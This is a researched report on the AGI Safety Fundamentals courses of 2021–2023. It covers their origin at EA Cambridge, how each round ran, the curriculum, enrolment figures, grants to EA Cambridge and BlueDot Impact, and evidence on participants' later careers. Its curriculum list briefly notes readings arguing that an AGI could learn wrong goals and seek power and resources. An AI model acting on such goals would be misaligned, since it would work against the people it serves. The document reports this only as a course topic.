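# Funding of the AGI Safety Fundamentals courses, 2021–2023

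## What were the courses, who ran them and how many people took part?

AGI Safety Fundamentals was a set of free online reading courses about the risks of advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. One course covered AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A second covered AI governance, work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Each week, participants went through assigned papers, blog posts and videos and discussed them in small groups. EA Cambridge, the effective altruism group in Cambridge, UK, ran the courses from 2021. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. In 2022 the organisers founded a non-profit, BlueDot Impact, to continue the work, and in 2023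 they renamed the courses AI Safety Fundamentals.

### From reading group to course

In November 2020, the only regular activity in Cambridge for people interested in AI safety was a group that met to discuss a paper or a blog post. Jamie Bernardi, who ran such a group and later co-founded BlueDot Impact, recalls in *How educational courses help build fields* that newcomers would fail to follow the discussion and not come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. Beginners had no obvious alternative. By Bernardi's account, they were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical posts, or to ask researchers for a call, which took up the researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask.

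Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge discussed this with Richard Ngo, a PhD student at the university who had worked as a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum. Bernardi remembers that the aim was only to create an onboarding course for the reading group.

Ngo mostly selected and ordered existing readings, so the organisers had little to produce and could concentrate on running the discussions. An earlier project, RAISE, had spent about two years making its own online course in AI safety, first with volunteers and then with paid staff. It closed after a research organisation and the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, both declined to support it. In November 2021 its founder added a note to the *RAISE post-mortem* saying that the Cambridge course was succeeding less because of money or senior staff than because existing material made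 it "orders of magnitude easier to produce". This is one person's reading of two projects, and RAISE did have money troubles (for its first year or so it never had more than two months' funding in hand). The explanation is more credible, though, because the founder could easily have blamed the funders instead.

The first round, from January to March 2021, also trained future facilitators. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups signed up, and Ngo and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, each led five of them in seven weeks of discussion. Ngo then revised the curriculum substantially. When EA Cambridge opened applications to anyone in late May, Erwan expected about 50 and got more than 250. Lockdowns probably helped, since many people were looking for things to do online. Bernardi thinks so many applied because effective altruists had promoted AI safety for years without giving interested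 people much to do about it.

### How a round worked

The organisers first ranked everyone they had accepted by knowledge of AI safety, knowledge of machine learning and career stage. They split the ranking into blocks of 15 and asked each block, together with three facilitators of similar background, when they were free. A scheduling program then looked for three weekly times that each suited five participants and one facilitator. Each of these groups formed a cohort, which stayed together for the whole course. Groups with mixed backgrounds would have had the same problem as the original reading group. The calendar tool showed people in India only one hour of each day instead of 24, so Erwan had to enter their availability by hand.

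The summer 2021 round opened in mid-July with a talk by Ngo on machine learning, for participants with little background in it. Seven weekly 90-minute discussions followed, each with about two hours of reading beforehand. Facilitators worked from a guide with prompts for each session, and the organisers offered them a one-hour training workshop. After the seventh week, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on their own project. EA Cambridge also held five talks by researchers, which drew around 30 people each, and two socials, which drew about ten. Participants who filled in the final survey reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, including the discussions.

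Later rounds kept this format. The organisers began offering facilitators a stipend for the early 2022 round and hoped to run some of its cohorts in person. In *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, they described the alignment round of February to April 2023 as eight weeks of reading and small-group discussion followed by a four-week project.

### What participants read

In the version of the alignment curriculum that Ngo maintained in 2022, the first half sets out why people worry about AGI and the second half covers technical proposals for dealing with it. An optional week on machine learning comes first. The remaining weeks run as follows:

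- Week 1 asks what AGI is, and when it might arrive.
- Week 2 covers how an AI could end up with the wrong goals. Designers may reward the wrong behaviour, or a system may learn a different goal even from the right reward. The readings add Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give an AGI a reason to seek power and resources.
- Week 3 turns to how misaligned AGI might cause a catastrophe, and what kinds of work might prevent it.
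- Week 4 is about training AI on human examples and human feedback.
- Week 5 is about tasks too complex for people to judge directly, and ways of breaking them into parts that people can judge.
- Week 6 covers interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.
- Week 7 combines AI governance, careers, and agent foundations, a mathematical approach to how an AI relates to the world it acts in.

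Working from existing readings also made the curriculum easy to change. When Ngo posted an outline in October 2021, a former participant objected that the required readings for week 2 now assumed AGI would have large-scale goals, an assumption the course had taught them to question. Ngo agreed and swapped in a different reading. By early 2023 the course had a week on adversarial techniques for supervising AI, and cohorts could choose between governance and agent foundations in week 7, according to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, notes published by Reynolds, a facilitator.

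The governance course began as a short reading list, which the organisers assembled because some applicants in summer 2021 wanted to study policy. It replaced the last three weeks of the alignment curriculum for those cohorts. Only three of the round's 28 facilitators specialised in policy or governance. For the next round, governance had its own curriculum, with eight weeks of readings and a four-week project. Organisers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a student and faculty group, wrote the curriculum with Ngo's help, and its designer announced it in *AI Governance Course*.

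BlueDot Impact replaced that curriculum in 2023. Reynolds's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* lists weekly topics including safety standards and regulation, controls on the spread of AI chips, and international agreements, with a final week on careers. This made it a full policy course, whereas the summer 2021 governance course had three weeks of governance reading.

### How many people took part

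Summer 2021 is the only open round for which the organisers published a reasonably full set of numbers.

| Round | Applications | Participants or places offered | Facilitators | Known attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2021, pilot | No open call | 10 participants | 2 | Unpublished |
| Summer 2021, alignment with a small governance track | 258 or 268 | 168 accepted | 28 | About 120 attended at least 75% of discussions |
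| Early 2022, alignment | 450 | 342 offers | Unpublished | Mostly unrecorded |
| Early 2022, governance | Unpublished | Unpublished; perhaps about 180 | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| February–April 2023, alignment | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Not tracked at the start of the year |
| July–September 2023, governance | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The summer 2021 course had 33 cohorts of about five participants each, with five facilitators leading two cohorts each. About 120 people, 71% of those accepted, came to at least three quarters of the discussions. Attendance varied a good deal between cohorts, and a few dwindled to nothing while others thrived. The final survey was answered by 83 people, about half the intake. Their median age was 24, and 82% were men.

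The organisers gave the number of applications for that summer as 268 in one place and 258 in another, and Bernardi later put it at 230. The organisers also used 230 in an August 2022 job advert, *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, where they wrote that the programme had grown from 15 to 230 to 520 participants. That figure is too high for participants, since there were only 168, or 196 people including the 28 facilitators. My best guess is that it was a rough count of applicants, listed as participants by mistake. EA Cambridge accepted a little under two thirds of applicants whether the total was 268 or 258.

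The 2022 alignment course matters more because the organisers later based their career statistics on it. BlueDot Impact reports 450 applications and 342 offers of a place. It refers to all 342 people as participants and alumni, although nobody knows how many finished the course. The organisers had an attendance form for each session, but facilitators mostly ignored it. If attendance matched that of summer 2021, about 240 of the 342 came to most of the discussions. The true number could well be lower, since the round was twice the size and the organisers were sending last-minute messages to find enough facilitators.

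Bernardi gives a completion rate of 75% to 80% for the courses. A later comment by Bernardi explains that completion meant attending all eight discussions and that the figure came from memory. The figure looks too high, because in the one open round with published attendance, only 71% met the easier standard of attending three quarters of the sessions.

The only evidence for the size of the 2022 governance course is the total of 520 in the job advert. If that total covers both 2022 courses and counts offers, subtracting the 342 alignment places leaves 178 for governance. Both assumptions are plausible, but the error over the 230 figure is a reason not to rely on the result.

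The rounds are numbered inconsistently. *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme*, which recruited for early 2022, called that round the third iteration, counting the ten-person pilot. BlueDot Impact later called the 2022 alignment course the second iteration, apparently leaving out the pilot, so dates identify the rounds more reliably. The company history in BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists a "first AI safety course with 400 participants" in 2022. That figure matches neither the 342 offers nor the 520 participants, and the course was not the team's first.

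For 2023 there are only annual totals. BlueDot Impact's history lists 900 people trained that year, which seems to include 100 participants in a pilot course on pandemics as well as those in the AI courses. BlueDot Impact reported, in a description of its work that sets out plans for 2024, that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, but its annual figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1,300. The larger number may include people from early 2024 or be based on a looser measure than graduation. Either way, it is a poor basis for estimating the size of any single round.

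All these figures exclude people who used the readings without joining an official cohort. Ngo and the organisers published the curricula openly, and BlueDot Impact estimates that more than 100 local groups around the world have used them to run their own courses.

### From EA Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

By 2022 the courses had outgrown the way they were run. Two people spent two weeks assessing applications for that year's alignment course, and one person then spent three months full-time on logistics. By August, 650 people had registered interest in the next round, before the organisers had advertised it through their usual channels. The team was also running a similar course on alternative proteins and wanted to add more subjects.

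That same month the organisers founded BlueDot Impact in Cambridge to work solely on the courses. Its co-founders included Bernardi and Erwan, whom the podcast Hear This Idea introduced as the previous executive director of EA Cambridge. Ngo, by then at OpenAI, remained the designer of the alignment curriculum. The round that began in February 2023 therefore had the same team and curriculum author as earlier rounds, under a different organisation. Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, the registered company behind EA Cambridge, ran the courses up to early 2022, so grants from that period are in its name, while those for the 2023 courses are in BlueDot Impact's.

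## Who paid, how much, and what did the money cover?

No known grant was specifically for AGI Safety Fundamentals. Funders gave money to the two organisations that ran the courses, EA Cambridge and BlueDot Impact, which both also did other work. The largest known grant to EA Cambridge was $200,000 in late 2021 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects meant to strengthen the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy, a much bigger grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, then became the main funder. Between June 2022 and July 2023 it recommended three grants to BlueDot Impact, totalling about $3.94 million. These were for general support, so BlueDot Impact could spend them on any of its work.

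The table also includes two grants that are easy to mistake for course funding.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Did it pay for the courses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | Richard Ngo | Up to $150,000 | Tuition and living costs for a PhD | No |
| May–August 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | EA Cambridge | $50,450 | Summer research fellowship | No |
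| September–December 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC | $200,000 | Office, facilitators and staff | Probably, in part |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BlueDot Impact | $2,009,000 | General support | Yes, along with other work |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | BlueDot Impact | £300,000 ($388,890) | General support | Yes, along with other work |
| July 2023 | Open Philanthropy | BlueDot Impact | £1,220,321 ($1,542,364) | General support | Yes, along with other work |

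### The first two rounds

It is unclear who paid for the pilot and the summer 2021 course. EA Cambridge does not appear among the 26 grants in *May 2021* (2021), the EA Infrastructure Fund's report on its first round that year. Another possible source was the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports local EA groups. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) report in *May-August 2021* that it offered groups money for rooms, advertising and food, and for specific projects such as discussion courses. EA Cambridge could have applied for this money, but it is unclear whether it did.

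The early rounds cost little to run. Facilitators worked without a stipend, the readings were free, and the discussions took place on four paid Zoom accounts that EA Cambridge also used for its other programmes. A funder gave the organisers money to send each applicant a free book about AI safety. An app that paired participants for one-to-one calls would have cost $479 a month to cover everyone, so the organisers stayed on the free plan, which could match only 24 of the about 200 people in the programme.

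The main cost was probably Dewi Erwan's time, since Erwan did most of the organising in summer 2021. It is not clear who, if anyone, paid for that time before the autumn.

### The $200,000 grant to EA Cambridge

The first substantial grant came from the Infrastructure Fund, just before the early 2022 round. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) gives the grant's purpose as building the EA community in Cambridge. The money was to cover office space, facilitators for "various fellowships", and several full-time employees. The grant was the fourth-largest of the period, in which the fund gave away about $2.4 million.

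Buck Shlegeris, who assessed the application with Emma Williamson, wrote that AGI Safety Fundamentals had been "very valuable" and that he was keen to see the same people "try to do more things". The course was therefore a reason for the grant, but it may have been only a small part of what the money was for.

Even so, some of the money very likely reached the course. EA groups often called their reading and discussion programmes fellowships, and the organisers had modelled this one on an introductory "EA Fellowship". The dates also fit, since by mid-December 2021 EA Cambridge was advertising a stipend of £800, about $1,000, for facilitators in the next round. They could keep the stipend or donate it to EA Cambridge or EA Funds, the group of grantmaking funds that includes the Infrastructure Fund.

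### Grants for other work

The $50,450 that EA Cambridge received earlier in 2021 paid for the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative's summer programme, not the courses. In that programme, ten fellows spent eight weeks researching threats to humanity's survival. A separate $25,239 grant to Cambridge AI Safety Labs and any money for the organisers' work on alternative proteins could also be mistaken for course funding.

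It is less clear whether the grant to Ngo counts as funding for the courses. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), it covered a three-year PhD at Cambridge comparing human intelligence and AGI. Ngo had applied too late for university funding and would otherwise have had to wait a year. The plan did not include the curriculum, but without the grant Ngo might not have been in Cambridge that November, when the conversation with Erwan led to the first course. Ngo had moved to OpenAI by late 2021, so the final cost may have been well below $150,000.

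The same fund granted $4,800 to Anson Ho, who had already taken the course, to study how quickly AI might advance. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues list the grant in *December 2021* and mention the Cambridge course as part of Ho's preparation. None of the money went to the course's organisers.

### Open Philanthropy's support for BlueDot Impact

Most of Open Philanthropy's grant money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures dates the $2,009,000 award to June 2022 and lists it under effective altruism. The stated aim was "growing and empowering the EA community", and Good Ventures does not mention AI or any particular course in describing the award.

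The date is odd because the organisers did not launch BlueDot Impact until August. They may have applied under the planned organisation's name, or Open Philanthropy may have put the new name on an award it had already approved. It is also unclear who held the money at first, since BlueDot Impact Ltd was not incorporated until 27 June 2023, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*. Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC is the obvious candidate because it already existed and the organisers worked there, but another charity could have held the grant for them.

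The second grant, £300,000, came in the month the company was registered. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* (2023) dates the grant to June. Open Philanthropy describes BlueDot Impact as running online courses to help people "increase the impact of their careers", again without singling out AI. The award in Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (July 2023)* (2023) was four times as large and came a month later. The smaller grant may have been meant to keep the team going while Open Philanthropy finished assessing the larger request, or while the new company was being set up.

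BlueDot Impact could spend all of this money on any subject, but AI was clearly its main activity. If the 900 people it trained in 2023 include the 100 in the pandemics pilot, about eight in nine students were on AI courses. Dividing the $3.94 million in the same proportion would give about $3.5 million for AI. This estimate is rough because a new course with few students can take as much staff time as an established one with many, and because BlueDot Impact did not spend all the money in 2023.

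### How the funders were connected

Open Philanthropy gave the Infrastructure Fund $500,000 in October 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, so the two were not fully independent sources of money. The $200,000 award to EA Cambridge appears in grant listings under the same month.

The fund expected to give away more than $5 million in 2021 but had received only $1.4 million in donations by November. It pooled its money, so nobody can trace the Cambridge grant to a particular donor, but Open Philanthropy was probably already paying some of the courses' costs indirectly.

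Its contributions then grew quickly. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022) describes a two-year grant of $7,783,000, awarded in February 2022 for the Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund to regrant. In September, Open Philanthropy added $4,929,000 for the Infrastructure Fund alone. Neither grant should be counted in the total for the courses, because the funds supported many other projects and there is no sign that this money went to BlueDot Impact.

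As its reliance on Open Philanthropy grew, the Infrastructure Fund tentatively decided that by default it would not fund an organisation that already had an Open Philanthropy grant and planned to apply for another. Daniel and colleagues explain that such an organisation might otherwise receive more than Open Philanthropy intended, and both funders would be assessing the same work. The fund allowed exceptions, for example for an urgent opportunity or a project that Open Philanthropy's grant did not cover.

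BlueDot Impact was the kind of organisation this policy described from June 2022. That may be why all its known grants for 2022 and 2023 came from Open Philanthropy, although the policy was tentative and BlueDot Impact may not have applied elsewhere. Either way, Open Philanthropy had a lot of influence over how large the courses could become.

Some of the people also overlapped. Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Open Philanthropy. Evan Hubinger, who had led half of the pilot's participants, was one of the fund's managers by late 2021. The fund is not known to have paid for the courses, which makes these overlaps less important. But because a small group of people both ran and funded projects like this one, support from several EA funders is weaker evidence of a course's quality than support from unconnected funders would be.

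### What a place cost

BlueDot Impact gives a cost for only one of the early rounds. BlueDot Impact estimates that the 2022 alignment course cost roughly £440 per student. Multiplying that by the 342 places offered gives a total:

342 × £440 = £150,480

This was about $200,000 at the exchange rate of early 2022. Open Philanthropy's first grant could have paid for ten such courses, but the organisers cannot have had that money when the course began in January, because Open Philanthropy did not award the grant until June.

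The total is also about the same as the Infrastructure Fund's entire grant to EA Cambridge. That grant also had to pay for an office, new staff and other programmes, including a governance course in the same months. So unless £440 is too high, EA Cambridge must have had other income or covered some of the costs later.

BlueDot Impact does not break down the £440, but two parts of it can be estimated. An £800 stipend divided among a cohort of five comes to £160 per student, or about £55,000 for 342 places. Assessing applications and handling logistics together took about four months of staff time, which comes to £17,000 at an assumed cost of £50,000 a year per employee.

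Together, the two come to around £72,000, a little under half the total. The rest may have paid for managers' time, software, events and a share of the rent. Stipends could have cost less than estimated, since some facilitators may have donated theirs or led two cohorts for one payment.

The £440 probably doesn't cover all the work that went into creating the course. Ngo had already written the curriculum when the round began, and researchers paid by other organisations had written the readings. Visiting speakers and participants also gave their time.

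The figures also depend on who BlueDot Impact counted as a student. If it divided its costs by all 342 offers, it included people who dropped out or never came, and the cost was about £630 for each of the estimated 240 regular attenders. If it counted only people who took part, the course cost less than £150,000 in total. With 240 students, for example, the total would be about £106,000.

### Why the cost rose in 2023

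In a 2024 fundraising document, BlueDot Impact puts its cost per student in 2023 at £1,200, nearly three times the 2022 figure. It also says it trained 800 people in 2023, which implies spending of about £960,000. Its company history gives the number of people as 900, but the lower number may leave out the pandemics pilot.

One likely reason for the rise is that BlueDot Impact was now a separate organisation with its own staff and overheads. It was also building software to do work that the team had done by hand, so some of the 2023 spending was an investment in later rounds. By 2024 it had automated most of the administration, including assessing applications and forming cohorts. Part of the apparent increase could also come from a difference in what the figures cover, since the 2022 figure is for a single course, whereas the 2023 figure looks like the whole organisation's spending divided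 by its students.

BlueDot Impact expected its cost per student to fall to £550 in 2024 as it grew to about 3,000 students, though its total spending would rise to about £1.65 million. In the same document, it asked donors for $200,000 to $400,000 to run one round of a course for 400 students, or $500 to $1,000 per student. The 2022 alignment course cost around $590 per student, near the bottom of that range.

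### Comparison with summer programmes

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer programme for up to 100 students. If the programme spent the full amount, it cost at least $4,900 per student, about eight times the cost of a place on the 2022 alignment course.

But the two programmes were quite different. ML Safety Scholars was an intensive nine-week programme that taught machine learning as well as safety, and it paid its students. AGI Safety Fundamentals took four or five hours a week, did not teach people to build AI systems, and paid only the facilitators. The Cambridge summer research fellowship is a case similar to ML Safety Scholars, at $50,450 for ten fellows, or just over $5,000 each. Both summer programmes had to support people through weeks of study or research, while people could take the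 reading course alongside a job or a degree. The reading course's low price mostly reflects that difference, and is not good evidence that its organisers were unusually efficient.

### Later grants

In 2024 BlueDot Impact was seeking $5 million for its 2024–2026 budget. Open Philanthropy (2024) awarded it £3,867,018 ($4,977,548) over two years, but later reduced the amount. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy awarded a further $25.6 million over three years, so it is the source of most of the $35 million that BlueDot Impact reports having raised since 2022.

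## What did participants do afterwards, and how much was due to the course?

According to BlueDot Impact, 123 of the 342 people offered places on the 2022 alignment course were working roughly full-time on AI safety by early 2024, up from 18 when they applied. BlueDot estimates that about 20 of the newcomers would have done something else without the course. Most of the others already wanted to work in the field. This is the only known count of career changes from any round between 2021 and 2023. It has no comparison group, so the true effect could be well above or below 20.

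### The summer 2021 survey

For the summer 2021 course, there is only a survey of what participants intended to do. At the end of the course, EA Cambridge asked them in a single form how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety and how likely they had been before the course. The 83 people who answered gave an average of 57.5% for before and 68.0% for after.

EA Cambridge asked both questions at the end because applicants might exaggerate their commitment to get a place, which would make their application forms a poor baseline. But people who have just spent seven weeks on a course may remember having been less committed than they were, because that makes the course seem worthwhile. They were also answering the people who had given them the course for free. A confidential question after admission but before the first session would have largely avoided both problems.

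The response rate matters at least as much. About half of the 168 participants answered, and they were probably the more enthusiastic half, since people who had stopped coming had little reason to fill in a form. If the other 85 didn't change their plans at all, the average rise across all participants was 5.2 points, which taken literally means about nine extra careers in AI safety. That figure is rough, because few people can forecast their own careers so precisely.

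EA Cambridge also asked facilitators how many members of their cohort were at least 80% likely to go into AI safety. The 15 of 28 who answered gave an average of 1.5. If the other cohorts were similar, that would be about 50 people across all 33 cohorts, or 30% of participants. These guesses are some evidence, since facilitators talked with participants every week, but they may include people who would have entered the field without the course.

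Of the participants who answered, 49% were as concerned about AI as before the course, 42% had become more concerned, 5% were less concerned and 4% were unsure. Some of those who had become more concerned had learned about new ways things could go wrong, or had realised how few people were working on the problem. Those who were less concerned felt they understood the subject better and had noticed how much researchers disagreed.

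The organisers published comments from participants that describe several effects. One participant said they would "probably not have taken AI safety seriously at all" without the course. Another said they would have spent "another year or two" reading papers occasionally, with less idea of which ones mattered. A third already planned to leave a job to spend more time on AI safety, and said the weekly sessions made it easier to get started. A fourth had considered the field on and off for five years and decided against it. The organisers chose which comments to publish, so the selection doesn't show how common each effect was.

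*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers a separate set of 61 survey answers from the programme about people's next steps. The great majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two planned to seek funding. No published follow-up shows how many succeeded.

### How BlueDot Impact counted career changes

The study of the 2022 course went further by looking at what participants were doing two years later. Erwan published it on 20 May 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's *Blog*. It started from the application forms, which had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. From these, BlueDot Impact judged that 18 of the 342 people (5%) were already working in the field.

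BlueDot Impact then looked each person up online, checking LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It also surveyed alumni in January 2024. The searches and survey together produced the figure of 123, which BlueDot Impact gives as 37% of the intake. The correct share, 123 out of 342, is 36%, so the error is negligible.

The increase of 105 people has two parts:

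- 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot Impact believes the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.
- 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. Some had other plans, and some had not planned a career at all. After comparing their applications with their later actions and survey answers, BlueDot Impact concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course. In its closing summary it counts all 20.

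This split makes the study much more useful than a placement rate alone. A reader who cares only about people the course redirected can ignore the 85, and BlueDot Impact does not claim that they would have stayed out of the field without the course.

The count has some weak points. BlueDot Impact did not know who had attended, so some of the 123 may have dropped out early or never come. It does not give the survey's response rate, or how many people it counted from an online profile alone. The evidence for 2022 came from an application form, while the evidence for 2024 came from a web search and a survey. A search could miss people who keep little online, which would make 123 too low. It could also include people who had started describing much the same work as AI safety once the term became more popular.

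BlueDot Impact does not define "working on AI safety" either. The category could cover alignment research, policy work, a related PhD or running courses for other people. It must be fairly broad, because rough estimates in 2023 put the number of alignment researchers worldwide at about 300, and one reading course is unlikely to have produced a third of them.

Readers raised a similar problem when the study appeared as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. The title there originally described the 37% as "having an impact". One reader, who liked the course overall, objected that people can have an impact in many ways without working on AI safety, and found the post too much like marketing to trust. Another thought the 5% and 37% were results from two successive years. The author fixed the title by changing the wording to "working on AI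 safety", but a count of jobs can't show how much good the 123 people were doing.

### Would they have entered the field anyway?

Many participants would probably have found jobs in AI safety without the course, although the evidence comes from different rounds and a career can take more than two years to begin. Four in five of the newcomers had told the organisers beforehand that they wanted to work in the field. The organisers also selected participants, presumably favouring people they thought could contribute. Looking back in the summer 2021 survey, participants put their chances of an AI safety career before the course at better than even.

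The field also grew quickly between the applications and the count. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AGI went from a niche interest to a regular subject in the news. BlueDot Impact itself notes that there were far more opportunities by 2024 than in 2022. People with no plans in January 2022 could have come across AI safety through the news, a friend or a job advert in the next two years. The 20 had also all applied for a course on AI safety, so they already had some interest in it.

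The true number could also be higher than 20. If applicants exaggerated their commitment, as EA Cambridge suspected in 2021, some of the 85 were less set on AI safety than their forms suggested, and the course may have persuaded them to pursue it. Others may have been sincere but would have given up without the course's readings, deadlines and people to talk to.

BlueDot Impact does not say how many of the 342 started with no interest in an AI safety career, or how many wanted to enter the field and then didn't. If 40 started with no interest, half of them changed direction, which would be remarkable. If 150 did, only about one in eight changed direction, and the growth of the field could explain much of that.

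*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) points out that even if a person would not have entered the field without the course, hiring them adds to the field only if the employer could not have found someone equally good. Otherwise the course has mostly changed who has the job. This was a real possibility for the early courses. In late 2021 the organisers wanted to warn participants that jobs in the field were scarce. It is less of a worry for alumni who started organisations or won grants for new research, but BlueDot Impact does not separate them from people who filled existing posts.

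Several people defended training programmes in reply to Thomas-Walters. Ryan Kidd of MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, argued that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, and that it need not be the only reason they were hired. Others pointed out that programmes introduce future co-founders to each other and save employers time by screening candidates.

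The argument about speed applies well to the reading course and fits the comments from 2021. The argument about screening applies less well. The 2022 course accepted three quarters of its applicants, so an employer could not have learned much from seeing it on a CV.

### What each career change cost

The 2022 course cost about £150,000, if BlueDot Impact's figure of £440 per student covers everyone with an offer. That is about £1,400 per newcomer if all 105 newcomers entered the field because of the course, and about £7,500 if only 20 did. The percentages below are shares of the 324 people who were not already working on AI safety.

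| Who would have entered anyway? | Number | People added by the course | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 (0%) | 105 | £1,400 |
| One in five | 65 (20%) | 40 | £3,800 |
| The 85 who already wanted to | 85 (26%) | 20 | £7,500 |
| Those 85 and half of the 20 | 95 (29%) | 10 | £15,000 |
| All the newcomers | 105 (32%) | 0 | No one added |

The £1,400 figure is not credible as the cost of a new AI safety worker, since it assumes that none of the 85 people with plans to enter the field would have done so without the course. The £7,500 figure is much more reasonable, but it is very sensitive to the share of people who would have entered anyway. If that share were 29% instead of 26%, half of the 20 would have entered without the course, and the cost would double to £15,000.

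Those figures exclude the benefit of helping the other 85 start sooner. BlueDot Impact does not estimate how much time they saved. If each saved three months, the course added about 21 years of work on AI safety, at around £7,000 a year even if the whole cost of the course is assigned to this benefit. If each saved six months, the cost per year would halve. On these assumptions, helping people start sooner could matter as much as changing their plans.

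The calculation also leaves out participants' time and later training. At the 4.8 hours a week that participants reported in 2021, 240 regular attenders would have spent about 9,000 hours on the course, or about 450 hours for each of the 20. Many of them would have spent some of that time reading about AI safety anyway. Later training also helped some people get jobs, and someone who took the reading course and then MATS could appear as a success in both programmes' results. Adding the two programmes' results together would count that person twice, while a funder would have paid for both programmes.

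### The comparison nobody made

The organisers turned down 108 applicants in 2022 and had the same information about them as about the other applicants. BlueDot Impact could have looked them up online in the same way. If 30% of them had entered the field by 2024, the course would look much less important than if only 5% had.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 AI safety training programmes, including BlueDot Impact, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Those that discussed what participants would have done without the training relied on asking them. Bernardi had written in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, "so you'll never know the counterfactual".

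Thomas-Walters thinks programmes could learn a lot by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Scores near the cut-off are not very reliable, so the two groups should be similar in most ways apart from the course. Programmes already have the scores and could check careers online without another survey, though they would need consent or another legal basis for using applicants' data this way. Comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected would be easier, but would probably overstate the course's effect because the accepted group was stronger to begin with.

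For the 2022 course, though, even a good comparison would have been too small to settle the main disagreement. Adding 20 people to the field is an effect of only 6 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 18 points with 50 people on each side of the cut-off, and around 10 with all 108 rejected applicants. The comparison could have ruled out the course being responsible for all 105 newcomers, but it could not have distinguished 20 additional people from 10 or none. Detecting a 6-point effect reliably would take nearly 900 people in each group, which would mean combining several rounds or programmes.

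Some commenters objected that comparing borderline applicants shows little about a programme's value if that value comes mainly from its two or three best participants. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, so the comparison is more useful for deciding whether to enlarge a course than for deciding whether to run it.

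Open Philanthropy may know more than it has published. Kidd reported that it had carried out several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS, and expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. Open Philanthropy did publish a survey of what had drawn people into work on the long-term future, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), but its respondents are from the year before the first course.

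### The other rounds and later courses

No known study follows the careers of participants in the governance course or in either of the 2023 rounds. BlueDot Impact mentions graduates at major AI companies, top universities and governments, but some of them probably worked there before they applied. The 2022 alignment results are a poor guide to the governance course, because that course may succeed by making a civil servant better informed in their current job.

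BlueDot Impact has since become much better at recording what happens during a course. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session, down from 71% in the March round. Half completed a project, up from 36%, and reviewers rated 56% of submitted projects as high quality, up from 42%. But these figures don't show whether anyone's career changed.

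The public evidence on careers has become less detailed. The 2022 study gave a baseline, a total and a breakdown by participants' earlier plans. In November 2026, BlueDot Impact was advertising that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role or explaining how it calculated the figure.

The 25% is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot Impact's other figures if it covers everyone the organisation has trained. More than 10,000 people have taken its courses, and a quarter of them would be over 2,500. Yet *Startup studio*, BlueDot Impact's earlier plan for recruiting founders, put the entire full-time AI safety workforce at about 2,000. The field has probably grown since then, and the 25% may include biosecurity jobs or cover only recent courses, but outsiders can't tell without a definition.
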